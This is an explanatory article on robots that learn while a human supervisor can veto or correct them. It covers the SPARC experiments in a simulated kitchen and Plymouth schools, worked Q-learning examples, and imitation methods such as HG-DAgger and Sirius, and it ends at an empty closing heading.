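# Treating a robot's behaviour under human supervision as optimal

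## What it means to treat supervised robot behaviour as optimal

Some robots learn while a person watches them and can override them at any moment. Designers of learning methods for such robots often take the shortcut of treating whatever the robot ends up doing as correct. This includes both the actions the person substitutes and the robot's own actions when the person does nothing.

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues describe testing a robot of this kind in two primary schools in Plymouth, England. The robot sat across a large touchscreen from a child of eight to ten, who was learning what animals eat by dragging them to their food. A teacher sat out of the child's view with a tablet. In one session the child fed a fly to the frog, and within two seconds the tablet showed that the robot was about to congratulate the child. The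 teacher told it to wait, then picked a congratulation herself a second and a half later. If she had done nothing, the robot would have congratulated the child after a short delay.

A proposal is the action the robot is about to take. The veto window is the time in which the teacher (also called the supervisor) can stop or replace a proposal. The window was two seconds for a simulated kitchen robot in *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017). It was three seconds in *SPARC* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues), where people supervised a robot that coached a second robot, which stood in for a child. A correction, or intervention, is an action that the teacher puts in place of a proposal. Silence means that she does not intervene.

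### States, actions and what a mistake costs

Whether an action is optimal depends on the standard used to judge it. The usual standard comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In the kitchen example, the robot has to bake a cake. A state is the whole situation at one moment: where the robot stands, where the bowl and the spoon are, and what is already in the bowl. An action is one thing the robot can do next, such as moving left, picking something up or using it. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward is a number that comes with each step: +1 for a finished cake, −1 for a failed attempt and −0.04 for any other step, which slightly penalises delay.

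Take a simplified version of the last stage. The robot stands at the oven with the filled tray in its hands and has three options. It can put the tray in the oven, which ends the task with +1. It can step away, which costs 0.04, and step back, which costs another 0.04, and then bake, for a total of 0.92. Or, let us suppose, it can ruin the batter and end with −1. These totals are the optimal action values of the three actions, written Q*: the total future reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. (Where chance plays a part, Q* is an average over what may happen. Many researchers also count later rewards for somewhat less than immediate ones, which the example leaves out.)

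The highest Q* available is the optimal value of the state, here 1. The loss of an action is the distance between the two:

loss of an action = optimal value of the state − Q* of the action

Baking has a loss of 0, stepping away has a loss of 0.08, and ruining the batter has a loss of 2.

An optimal action has zero loss. A policy is near-optimal if its expected total reward is within a stated margin of the best achievable, so the term means very little until someone states the margin. An acceptable action only has to meet some minimum standard, usually that it does no harm, and nobody has compared it with the alternatives. Someone watching the kitchen robot might well let it step away from the oven, since nothing bad follows. But if the robot steps away and comes back thirteen times before it bakes, its total reward is −0.04. It has lost all the available reward, even though it made the cake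 and no single step would have alarmed anyone.

### Three claims in one assumption

People who treat supervised behaviour as optimal tend to assert three things together:

- (a) the actions that the robot executes under supervision are good;
- (b) the record of those actions is good training data;
- (c) the autonomous policy that the robot learns from the record is good.

Claim (a) concerns the supervised policy, the behaviour that results when the robot acts and a teacher can override it. This behaviour mixes robot and human choices, so its quality depends partly on the robot's proposals and partly on the miss rate, m, which is the share of seriously wrong proposals that the teacher lets through. If the robot makes ten seriously wrong proposals in a session and m is 0.2, two reach the child. If the teacher is perfectly alert, m is zero, and the number of bad proposals hardly matters for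 claim (a).

The difference between supervised behaviour and the autonomous policy matters a great deal for claim (c), which concerns what the robot does when nobody can override it. Senft and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two, although they ran it to study workload. Ten members of a robotics research group supervised the coaching robot twice, once while it learned from their choices and once while it made random proposals. The robot performed about the same both times, but the supervisors had to step in more when the proposals were random. Those who met the random version second replaced about two thirds of its proposals. The robot's supervised behaviour was respectable even in the random condition, where it would have acted at random without a supervisor.

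A robot that has learned something falls between these cases, and the tutoring study gives some idea of how far apart they are. To make their robot autonomous, Senft and colleagues replaced the teacher's tablet with software that accepted every proposal after a short delay. In one logged minute with the twenty-third of 25 children, the supervised robot made eight proposals: five congratulations, two encouragements and a reminder of the rules. The teacher accepted two. Twice she had the robot move an animal towards its food instead. An autonomous robot with those eight proposals would have carried out all of them and given the child no hint about food.

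This picture is rough because each action changes the situation and therefore the next proposal. A refusal also does not prove that the proposal was bad. After many sessions, the teacher reported that she still tended to block the robot's suggestions even when they were valid, and the autonomous robot matched the supervised one on several measures of the children's play. The log is evidence that the supervised and autonomous policies can differ a lot, but not of which was better.

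The teacher's habit of blocking valid suggestions also makes claim (b) a separate matter. In her diary for the third session she wrote, "I'm skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". Refusing everything is a sensible way to protect the child, and every action the robot executes may then be a good one, because the teacher picked it. But the learning program in that study gave each refused proposal a negative reward, so it recorded sensible proposals as mistakes along with the inappropriate ones.

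The congratulation after the frog's meal raises a subtler version of the problem. The teacher held the robot back, then, a second and a half later, did what it had proposed. If the program counts her "wait" as a refusal, it records one example against congratulating and one in favour, in almost identical situations. The two examples are consistent only if the robot's description of the state includes whatever the teacher was waiting for. Here the description included how recently various things had happened, so the program had some chance of learning about timing. If she had been waiting for the child to look up, for example, the program could have learned this only if the robot also recorded where the child was looking.

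### Optimal by which measure

The kitchen task comes with its own rewards, which are the obvious measure of the robot's behaviour. The choice is much less obvious in a school, where at least three measures are available.

One could judge the robot's behaviour by how well it serves the task, which in Plymouth would mean how much the children learned about food webs, by whether it matches what the teacher intends, or by whether it matches what the teacher actually does, habits included. The last two can differ even for a single teacher. In the third session, the teacher noted in the diary that she was dismissing the robot's suggestions more than she wanted to. A robot that copied her behaviour in that session would have copied something she disapproved of.

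Senft and colleagues state that they aimed to reproduce the characteristics of the teacher's policy, not to reach an optimal one. They therefore compared how often the robot used each type of action, and how long after a feeding it did so, with and without the teacher. A robot could match the teacher on these measures without doing well at the task. The children's gains on knowledge tests hardly differed between the supervised robot and a robot that offered no help during the game.

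They are similarly careful about silence. They assume that proposals the teacher does not cancel are "acceptable", meaning socially and physically safe, even if not perfectly appropriate. This reading is modest and plausible. A teacher with a couple of seconds to decide can often tell whether an action would upset a child, but it is much harder to work out whether it is the best of the tutoring robot's 655 possible actions.

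The learning rule introduces the stronger reading. In the kitchen experiment, Senft and colleagues programmed the robot to add a reward of 0.25 to any proposal the teacher let pass and 0.5 to any correction. A proposal the teacher replaced got no reward. The robot keeps a running number for each action in each state and proposes the action with the highest number. Suppose all the numbers start out equal, and the robot proposes a mediocre action that the teacher lets pass. That action now has the highest number in that state, so the robot will propose it again next time, and its number will rise each time the teacher lets it pass. The number for a better action that nobody has tried doesn't change. The robot therefore comes to prefer an action the teacher merely tolerated, even though nobody claimed it was the best one.

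The program updates these running numbers with a variant of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q*, but the numbers are not estimates of Q*. The researchers left out the part of the update that passes reward from later steps back to earlier ones, because they wanted any learning to come from the teacher alone. The number for an action therefore reflects how the teacher has treated that action in that state. Whether it also ranks actions by how much future reward they bring depends entirely on the teacher. The paper's wording also suggests the stronger reading, since it describes the purpose of the teacher's control as learning "what the best action is for each state".

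### Why designers want the assumption

Treating a robot's supervised behaviour as optimal assumes a lot, but there are good practical reasons to do so for robots that deal with people.

The first advantage is that nobody has to write down a reward, which is harder to do for a well-timed word of encouragement than for a finished cake. Tutors and therapists know what good tutoring and therapy involve, but they seldom program robots, so they usually have to explain it to engineers over a long series of conversations. If every executed action counts as approved, the teacher can convey what she knows by running the session. Every proposed action she lets pass also becomes a labelled example, without any effort from her.

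Reinforcement learning normally relies on trial and error. A program can fail thousands of times in simulation without harming anyone, but simulators reproduce human behaviour poorly, so a social robot has to learn with real people. Its errors may then be hard to undo, because someone who loses trust in a robot may not give it another chance. Senft and colleagues had therapy for autistic children in mind, where they rule out random exploration altogether because it might do harm. They want the robot to learn during the sessions because they think the optimal behaviour is unlikely to be known in advance.

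Data is the remaining constraint. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *From Evaluating to Teaching*, point out that even at one example per second, gathering the data deep learning requires would take more than 250 hours. The tutoring robot had 25 sessions to learn to choose among 655 actions, using 210 numbers that described the game and the interaction. A teacher who steers the robot towards the relevant situations and marks the good actions makes a task of that size conceivable.

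These reasons depend on different parts of the assumption, though an argument for one part is easy to mistake for an argument for all three. Keeping children safe during training requires only claim (a), and the executed actions need only be acceptable. Learning without a written reward and from little data requires claim (b). Letting the robot eventually act without the teacher's supervision requires claim (c).

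In supervised autonomy, a robot acts by itself while a person can step in at any time. Its advantages are clearest in comparison with the alternatives. Under full remote operation, also called the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden operator chooses everything the robot does. Every recorded action is then a deliberate choice, so there are no silences to interpret, but the operator must give the robot full attention for as long as it is in use. Alternatively, the robot can act and the teacher can only reward it afterwards. This needs a simpler interface, but the teacher's feedback comes after the action has had its effect. In the kitchen, an expert who taught with rewards and hints could not keep the robot from ruining some attempts during training, whereas the same expert with a veto had no failures. Full autonomy requires no work from the teacher, but leaves nobody to catch mistakes.

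A veto takes time, which some situations don't allow. A car that detects an obstacle, for example, may have to brake before anyone can approve. A veto also lets the teacher's errors into the robot's policy along with her expertise. The teacher in Plymouth reported making a few errors, and she could press a button to delete a mistaken example from the robot's memory. But there was no way to repair an error's effect on the child, such as having the robot apologise. Senft and colleagues explain that this was because they had at first assumed the human's behaviour would be "constantly correct".

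## Letting a teacher veto each action: the SPARC experiments

The kitchen robot, the coaching robot and the tutor in Plymouth all used one method, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). The robot starts without any skills, under a teacher's supervision, and is meant to need her less as it learns from her choices. Senft and colleagues compare the method to predictive text on a phone, which suggests words, leaves the choice to the writer and gradually adapts to her. Unlike the phone, which waits for the writer to pick a word, a SPARC robot carries out its suggestion, even a bad one, unless the teacher stops it.

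This default saves the teacher a lot of clicking, but it means her silence has to affect both what the robot does and what it learns. The effect depends on the learning program, which SPARC does not specify. The coaching robot used a small neural network, the kitchen robot a table of numbers, and the school robot a memory of examples. The kitchen version is the easiest to follow by hand.

### One step in the kitchen

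At each step, the kitchen robot proposes the action with the highest running number and looks at the object or place involved, so that the teacher can see what it is about to do. During the two-second veto window, she can right-click on an object or location to make the robot do something else. Once the robot has acted, the program updates the number for the action it carried out, using a reward of 0.5 if the teacher corrected the robot or 0.25 if she did not intervene.

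The teacher has no button for praise. Senft and colleagues considered one redundant because every executed action is "either forced or passively approved by the teacher". That phrase is about as close as the paper comes to stating the assumption. The robot still receives twice as much reward for an action the teacher chose herself as for one she let pass.

The paper prints the update as follows (with slightly simplified notation):

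Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the running number for action a in state s, r is the reward, and max Q(s, ·) is the highest number for any action in that state. The learning rate α sets how far Q(s, a) moves towards its new target, and the discount γ sets how much of the highest number goes into that target.

Ordinary Q-learning updates using the highest number in the *next* state, which passes reward back to earlier steps. The printed rule uses the highest number in the current state instead, so each state's numbers reflect only what the teacher did there, and a mistake in one state doesn't change the numbers in another.

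### What happens when the teacher misses a mistake

Suppose the robot is in a state where one action is right and another is wrong. For illustration, all the numbers start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. The robot happens to propose the wrong action while the teacher is looking elsewhere, and the two seconds run out. The wrong action's number rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

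The wrong action now has the highest number, so the robot proposes it again the next time it is in that state. If the teacher misses it a second and a third time, its number rises to 0.244 and then 0.357. The fourth time, she notices and clicks on the right action. That action's number rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3566) = 0.410. This is more than 0.357, so the robot will propose the right action from then on.

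One more lapse would have changed the outcome:

| Times the teacher let the wrong action pass | Number of the wrong action | Number of the right action after one correction | What the robot proposes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.306 | right action |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.360 | right action |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.410 | right action |
| 4 | 0.464 | 0.459 | wrong action |
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.504 | wrong action |

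After four lapses, the teacher's correction still works immediately, because the robot does what she clicked on. But the next time it reaches that state, it proposes the same wrong action and she has to correct it again. The second correction raises the right action's value to 0.688, which is enough for the robot to propose it from then on. A teacher who assumes one correction was enough will be mistaken, and she may well have stopped watching that step.

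With these settings, the wrong action's number levels off at 2.5 however often the teacher lets it pass, and four corrections in a row are enough for another action to overtake it. With a discount of 0, a single correction would always be enough. The discount matters because a wrong action that already has the highest number raises its own target every time it passes. How many corrections the robot needs therefore depends on settings that the teacher never sees. Whatever the settings, a correction only raises the number of the action the teacher chooses instead and leaves the mistake's number unchanged.

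Senft and colleagues warn of this danger: if an action goes through because the teacher was inattentive or too slow, the program reinforces it and she has to correct it later. They add that such errors can turn into loops, in which the robot moves left, then right, then left again. The two moves happen in different states, so each lap reinforces both. At two seconds per proposal, four unwatched laps take about sixteen seconds. After that, with the illustrative settings, one correction is no longer enough in either state. Such loops occurred in their experiment, and people stuck in one tended to repeat the same action without really looking for another way out.

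The same rule also removes some loops. Suppose the teacher mistakenly sends the robot left, brings it back, and then has it pick up the bowl. Her first command gave "left" the number 0.25. Her later command gives "pick up" 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.363, which is higher, so the robot skips the detour when it works alone. Senft and colleagues count this as an advantage over replaying what the teacher did. It works because she gave a new command when the robot returned to the first state. If she had given none, the robot would have gone left again.

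### Forty people teach a robot to bake

To see whether people without technical training could teach this way, Senft and colleagues recruited 40 students and local residents, most of whom knew little about machine learning or robots. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to put a bowl on the table, add flour and eggs, mix them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had more than 10,000 possible states, and many wrong moves, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt in failure.

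Senft and colleagues compared SPARC with Interactive Reinforcement Learning, which Thomaz and Breazeal had introduced in the same kitchen in 2008. In that method, the robot acts first and the teacher then rates the action on a slider. After a negative rating, the robot tries to undo what it did. The teacher can also click on an object within the robot's reach to suggest doing something with it, but she cannot tell the robot to walk to the oven. Senft and colleagues used the same learning program for both methods and changed only how the teacher interacted with it.

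Every participant used both methods for three sessions each, and half began with SPARC. In each session they trained a robot from scratch for as long as they liked, up to 25 minutes. The robot then took a test alone, during which the program ignored the participant's clicks. The researchers gave one point for each of the six main steps the robot completed. The design thus separates the supervised policy, seen in training, from the autonomous policy, seen in the test.

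SPARC did better on nearly every measure. Participants using it reached failure states less often during training and got higher scores in the test. The median teaching time in the first session was 9.0 minutes with SPARC and 16.3 minutes with ratings. By the sixth session it was 1.5 minutes with SPARC and 3.0 with ratings, though some of the people using ratings may have lost motivation by then. On a standard questionnaire, those who began with SPARC reported an average workload of 8.95, compared with 12.9 for those who began with ratings. Thirty-eight of the 40 participants preferred SPARC, and half of the participants explained their preference in terms of control or commands. Ten found the robot that learned from ratings more natural, and one of them gave the reason "Because it was hard to control".

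Only one participant in eight managed to teach the robot the whole cake-baking task with ratings. In Thomaz and Breazeal's original experiment, only one of 13 had failed. Senft and colleagues point out that the earlier participants knew more about machine learning, and that their own participants often neglected to reward correct actions. That neglect is a good practical argument for treating silence as approval, because the program can then reward correct actions that people forget to praise.

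The size of the gap deserves some caution, though, because Senft and colleagues did not have the original code and had to rebuild both the kitchen and the rival method from published descriptions. They also left out the propagation of rewards for both methods, which probably hurt the rating-based method more. With SPARC the teacher can show the robot every step, so the program has little need to work out which early steps led to the cake. A teacher who can only rate actions afterwards depends much more on the program to work this out.

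The two phases of each session provide evidence about different parts of the assumption. The best evidence for claim (a), that the actions executed under supervision are good, is that the expert had no failures when able to veto the robot's actions. The expert, one of the authors, taught the robot five times with each method and followed a strictly optimal strategy. Sessions averaged 0.6 minutes with SPARC, compared with 4.5 minutes and 3.2 failures with ratings. The expert in effect had a miss rate of zero, the environment was deterministic, and the robot's next move was always visible beforehand, so claim (a) was almost guaranteed to hold.

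The other participants had failures with SPARC, although the median was zero by their last session with it. Some of these failures may have been bad proposals that the participant missed, and others may have been bad commands from a participant who had misunderstood the interface. One common misunderstanding was to click on an object that took two actions to use, as if the robot could plan ahead. The study doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, so it gives no estimate of the miss rate.

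The evidence for claim (c), that the robot then does well by itself, is weaker. Forty people each taught the robot with SPARC in three sessions. In 79 of these 120 sessions, about two thirds, the robot went on to bake the cake alone. A full score also means only that the robot completed all six steps. The successful participants used 47 different strategies, and a roundabout one could still get full marks, so the test doesn't show how close the robot's policy was to the best one.

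Before they started the test, fifteen of the participants let the robot go through the entire task without giving it a command, to check that it was ready. Their silence was deliberate, and it is fair to read it as approval of the finished cake. But the program credited every step along the way with 0.25, including detours.

### Seventy-five children and one teacher

The kitchen task has a correct recipe and no people in it. Senft and colleagues tested SPARC in schools to find out whether it could work without either simplification, and published the results in *Science Robotics* in October 2019.

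The experiment had 75 children in three groups of 25. In the first group, the robot explained the game and then gave no help. In the second, it offered help under the teacher's supervision and learned as it went. In the third, it worked autonomously, using what it had learned from the second group. The third group's sessions therefore had to come after the second group's, while the first group's sessions ran alongside both. Every child played four rounds of the food game and took a knowledge test before playing, halfway through and at the end.

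The table of numbers used in the kitchen experiment would not have worked here, because the robot had 210 inputs, nearly all of them continuous measurements such as the distance between two animals, and would almost never be in exactly the same state twice. Senft and colleagues therefore had the program store examples. When the teacher chose an action on her tablet, she could also mark which parts of the state were relevant to it. If she moved the mouse towards the wheat, for instance, she could mark the mouse and the wheat, and the program would ignore the wolf and the frog when it later looked for similar situations. Each example consisted of an action, the relevant part of the state and a reward of +1 or −1. To make a proposal, the program found the stored example of each action that was most similar to the current state and used it to estimate the action's reward.

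This version handled disagreement differently from the kitchen version. When the teacher simply refused a proposal, the robot received a negative reward, so it could learn that the action was wrong and not just that another was better. When she replaced the proposal with a different action, the program stored only her action. The program therefore learned different things from the two responses, even though she may have disliked the proposal equally in both cases.

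#### How closely the robot copied her

The autonomous robot used four types of action at different rates from the supervised robot, although the researchers had expected similar rates. They compared the rates using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. They count a factor above 3 as evidence of a difference and one below a third as evidence of no difference. The factors ranged from about 22 to more than 50,000 for congratulations, encouragements, reminders of the rules and moving an animal close to its food. The result was inconclusive only for drawing the child's attention to something. The robot did keep to the teacher's repertoire. For example, it hardly ever moved an animal away from something it could not eat, and she had hardly ever done so either.

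Senft and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the program uses its memory. Some stored examples resemble many situations, so the program retrieves them far more often than the teacher would have acted on them. Another likely cause is that nobody was refusing proposals any more, and the program could learn what the teacher would refuse only from her earlier refusals.

The timing matched much better. The researchers measured how long after the last feeding the robot carried out each type of action. They had not programmed any of this timing by hand, but it differed clearly between types. For all five types they analysed, the autonomous robot's timing was similar to the supervised robot's, with Bayes factors between 0.13 and 0.21.

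Timing relative to a feeding is still a narrow measure, because a robot could give a hint at the right moment but about the wrong animal. Senft and colleagues regard both comparisons as proxies, since nobody can fully describe a policy that maps 210 inputs to 655 actions.

#### What it did for the children

The researchers counted how many different correct pairs of animal and food each child discovered in a round. Children with either active robot found more than children with the passive one, with Bayes factors of 512 for the supervised robot and 246 for the autonomous one. The results showed no sign of a difference between the two active robots (0.15). The active robots also seemed to help children keep their animals alive for longer, but the evidence was less consistent. It was clear for the supervised robot compared with the passive one (118), but fell just short of the researchers'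 threshold for the autonomous robot (2.90), and the overall test across the three groups was inconclusive. In his doctoral thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, Senft (2018) puts the improvement over the passive robot at 10 to 30 per cent on the game measures.

But the children learned about as much from the game with all three robots. The researchers used knowledge tests to measure what fraction of the material a child did not know at the start he or she had learned by the end. The average was 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the autonomous one and 0.12 with the passive one, which did nothing. The Bayes factor for any effect of the robot's behaviour was 0.15, which counts as evidence that there was none.

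On claim (c), the game measures are therefore the better evidence. They suggest that the robot's help with children's play did not get noticeably worse when the teacher left. The study does not show whether that help was good compared with what else the robot might have done. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-designed policy, or even a random one, might have done no worse. Perhaps any robot that chats and points would encourage a child to try more combinations. A fourth group with a random robot could have settled this, although researchers would understandably be reluctant to try random actions on schoolchildren.

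The school study's evidence for claim (a) is the teacher's presence and the children's livelier play. Nobody went through the recordings to judge which of the executed actions were mistakes. The researchers' conclusion that the robot behaved appropriately throughout rests largely on the teacher's ability to stop anything she disliked. Using that ability as evidence for claim (a) assumes much of the claim itself.

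#### What one teacher cannot show

The researchers taught a robot in this way only once. The teacher was a doctoral student in psychology who knew little about machine learning and was unaware of the hypotheses (she later became one of the paper's authors). She practised in two sessions, the researchers reset the program, and she then supervised all 25 sessions. These gave the robot one set of examples, and it used the single policy learned from them with every child in the autonomous group.

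Testing with 25 children shows fairly precisely how this policy works with children of that age. But only one teacher taught the robot, so the study can't show how often this kind of teaching succeeds. Another teacher might have refused less often, marked less helpful features on the tablet, or been harder to imitate, and adding more children would not have averaged out these differences. The kitchen study is better suited to that question because it had 40 teachers who varied a great deal, and about a third of their attempts failed, but their robot never had to deal with a person.

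### Did the teacher's work get lighter?

The "progressively autonomous" in SPARC's name refers to the prediction that the teacher should have to step in less as the robot's proposals improve. The earliest study, by Senft and colleagues, gave this some support. Supervisors who started with the learning robot replaced 31 per cent of its proposals, then about two thirds of those from a robot that proposed actions at random. Those who started with the random robot changed little, replacing 50 per cent of its proposals and then 46 per cent of the learning robot's, although they rated working with the learning robot as lighter.

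The prediction failed in the schools. Over the 25 sessions, the numbers of proposals the teacher accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself all stayed roughly level. Yet she felt the work was getting easier, and she was soon typing up notes on a laptop at the start of sessions while keeping an eye on the tablet.

Her diary partly explains this. After refusing the robot's suggestions wholesale in the third session, she thought she was finding a better balance in the fourth, but called the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth session she began to trust it and let more of its suggestions through, though always with reservations. Around then she also noticed that the robot "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them".

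Senft and colleagues attribute the teacher's constant workload mainly to the robot making too many proposals, which sometimes left her no time to judge them. If so, the problem affects the robot's data as much as the teacher's effort. Rushing can make a teacher's approvals unreliable too, not just her refusals. If she had tended to let proposals pass when overwhelmed, the robot's memory would have filled with approvals that meant very little. The researchers suggest giving teachers control over the learning program's settings, which might include how often the robot makes proposals.

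Even if SPARC had worked as planned, it would have saved only part of the effort. Senft and colleagues wrote in their first paper that a therapist would have to step in less often but pay just as much attention. The kitchen study makes the same point. Because the robot acts unless the teacher stops it, she has to be ready at every step, including the many that turn out to need nothing from her.

### Repairing the teacher's mistakes

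In a workshop paper written before the full results of the school study were published, Senft and colleagues admitted that they had first assumed a teacher who was always right. To repair an error, they wrote, someone has to tell the learning program that the example was wrong, and someone has to deal with the error's effect on the people who were there.

The teacher's delete button did the first job. It was possible because the school robot stored each decision as a separate example, so she could remove one without changing the others. The kitchen robot had already blended each decision into a running number by the time a participant noticed a mistake, so the participant could only offset it with corrections.

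For the second job, Senft and colleagues planned to give later versions of the robot ways to recover, such as the missing apology. They also considered treating different kinds of action differently, so that the robot might carry out some immediately, some after a delay and some only once the teacher had said yes. If the teacher looked away when an action needed a yes, the robot would miss an opportunity rather than make a mistake. But the teacher would have to do the extra work of approving these actions, which the default was meant to avoid.

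The button and the apology both depend on somebody noticing the error. The teacher reported few errors, but she could report only the ones she noticed. If she missed an unsuitable proposal while writing her notes, she would not have pressed the button, and the robot would have entered the autonomous sessions with that proposal still recorded as one she had allowed.

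## Turning corrections and silence into training data

A SPARC robot proposes one action at a time and gives the teacher a couple of seconds to veto it. Cars and robot arms issue too many commands a second for this to work. Instead, the teacher watches the robot move, takes over the controls when something looks wrong, and hands them back afterwards. The recording contains some stretches of the teacher's actions and many more of the robot's. The designer of the learning method has to decide what each kind of stretch is evidence of, and claim (b), that the recording is good training data, depends on that decision.

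Most designers start from behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from a recording. For each recorded state, the program compares the action its policy would take with the action on record, then adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, write the objective as

minimise the average of ‖π(s) − a‖²

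where s is a recorded state, a is the recorded action, π(s) is the policy's action in that state, and the double bars measure the distance between the two actions. Nothing in this formula checks whether a was a good action. The program treats whatever is in the recording as the right answer, so the assumption of optimality enters through the choice of what to include and how heavily to count it.

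### Copying only the corrections

A policy trained to clone demonstrations makes small errors, which lead it into states the demonstrator never visited. It has nothing to copy there, so it makes larger errors. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by letting the partly trained policy act and asking an expert for the right action in the states it reaches. At each step, DAgger carries out either the expert's action or the policy's, chosen by a weighted coin toss.

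Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, object that people can't drive well under these conditions. A driver whose steering works only some of the time experiences it as lag and tends to overcorrect, which spoils the labels the program is trying to collect. In their human-gated version, the person decides when to take the wheel and keeps it until she gives it back. They describe her decision with a "permitted set", the states that she considers safe. Let g(s) be 1 if a state lies outside this set and 0 if it lies inside. Then

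executed action = g(s) × teacher's action + (1 − g(s)) × robot's action

and the program adds a state and an action to its training data only when g(s) = 1. It trains the next policy on these corrections together with the initial demonstrations.

This is the strongest reading of a correction, because it treats every action the teacher takes as the right one for the state she took it in. It assumes that she drives well in an emergency and that each state has only one right action. If she swerves ten degrees left around an obstacle one time and ten degrees right the next, driving straight ahead minimises the squared error. The teacher may also react to something the robot can't sense. Kelly and colleagues include this in their notation, where the human responds to the full state and the robot only to an observation of it, but the program copies her action whether or not the robot could sense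 what prompted it.

In HG-DAgger, the teacher's silence means only that she judged the state safe, and the program discards the actions the robot takes while she is silent instead of copying them. Kelly and colleagues do use the timing of her takeovers. Their policy is a group of neural networks, and they measure its "doubt" by how much the networks disagree. They record the doubt at every takeover and average the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above the threshold as when it started from states below it, and left the road about 20 times as often. The timing of takeovers therefore carried information about risk.

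Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. All the policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions, and each method then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little data from the real car for these differences to mean much statistically. They also note that the method is unsuitable wherever the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

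### Counting corrections more heavily

If the robot's own actions are discarded, the training data won't show what the current policy does well, so the next policy may behave quite differently and make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Mandlekar and colleagues met this problem with simulated robot arms, which remote operators watched in a web browser and steered by moving a smartphone. Two of the tasks were threading a rod through a ring and putting a pod into a coffee machine. Both have what the researchers call bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements works and operators tend to take over.

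Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps both kinds of stretch and draws equal numbers of examples from each:

minimise ‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

The subscript I marks human interventions, and R marks the robot's own actions. In a recording with 900 robot actions and 100 human ones, each human action therefore counts nine times as much as each robot action.

Training now also treats the robot's action as correct when the operator doesn't intervene, but gives it less weight. A policy already tends to repeat its earlier actions, so the second term mostly preserves its behaviour while the first term changes what it does at the bottlenecks. Mandlekar and colleagues call this regularisation. But the second term preserves bad habits as well as good ones, because the program can't distinguish a movement the operator liked from one she tolerated.

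They justify the rule with a derivation that treats the teacher as the curator of a dataset. Let τ be one attempt at the task from start to finish, R(τ) its total reward, p(τ) the probability that the current policy would produce it, and q(τ) the probability of the attempt in the curated recording. They consider

J = the average over recorded attempts of log R(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)

which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's expected reward. The teacher raises J by intervening so that successful attempts become more common in the recording, while the last two terms penalise her for straying far from what the policy would do. The program then raises J by fitting the policy to the recording, which is behavioural cloning. If the two keep taking turns, J can only rise. However, this is only true if the teacher's interventions really do improve the recording in this sense. The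 derivation doesn't show that they do, and an operator who is trying to get a pod into a coffee machine isn't solving an optimisation problem about datasets.

The experiments are more persuasive. With three operators on the coffee task, the final policies succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts, against 69.6 per cent with HG-DAgger and 64.9 per cent for policies cloned from the same amount of complete human demonstrations. Results varied a good deal between operators, and each figure comes from the best version of the policy saved during training, which inflates the results for all the methods. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their rule to the recordings that operators had made with HG-DAgger, the success rate was 85.6 per cent, so most of the improvement over HG-DAgger came from how the program used the data.

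The weighting mattered as well as the extra data. On the threading task with one operator, the full method reached 87 per cent, while a version that kept all the robot's actions but didn't rebalance them reached 75 per cent, about the same as HG-DAgger.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refine the weights in a system called Sirius, which learns while the robot is already doing its job. They sort the recording into four classes: human demonstrations, human interventions, robot actions shortly before an intervention, and all other robot actions. The program then minimises

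− the average of w(c) × log π(a | s), with w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action, P(c) is the share of the data in class c, and P*(c) is the share the designers want that class to have. The designers set P* to one half for interventions and to zero for the actions just before an intervention. Demonstrations keep the share they already have in the data, and the remaining robot actions make up the rest.

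Suppose a recording consists of 20 per cent demonstrations, 10 per cent interventions, 5 per cent actions shortly before an intervention and 65 per cent other robot actions. The weights are 1 for a demonstration, 5 for an intervention, 0 for an action shortly before one, and 30/65, or about 0.46, for any other robot action. An intervention counts almost eleven times as much as an action the teacher let pass.

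Liu and colleagues varied the share given to interventions in two simulated tasks and found that performance peaked at one half. They suspect that a smaller share wastes the interventions and a larger one leaves the training data too uniform. They report success rates 8 per cent higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots. However, they tested only one trained policy per method on the real robots, in 32 trials each, and a single person supervised each task.

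They also tested which recordings a robot with limited memory can discard. The only strategy that did as well as keeping everything was to discard the attempts with the fewest interventions first. In one task, with a limit of 500 attempts out of more than 3,000, the program even learned twice as fast. Discarding the attempts with the most interventions first worked less well. This suggests that a long stretch of approval without interventions adds little to what the policy already does, though it doesn't make silence worthless, since the attempts with more interventions also cover a wider variety of situations.

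With Sirius, the teacher's workload fell over the rounds, which had not happened with SPARC in the schools. A later comparison tested Sirius against *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects some of its own failures. Over three rounds, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius, though ARMADA needed more help at first.

### Silence as "good enough"

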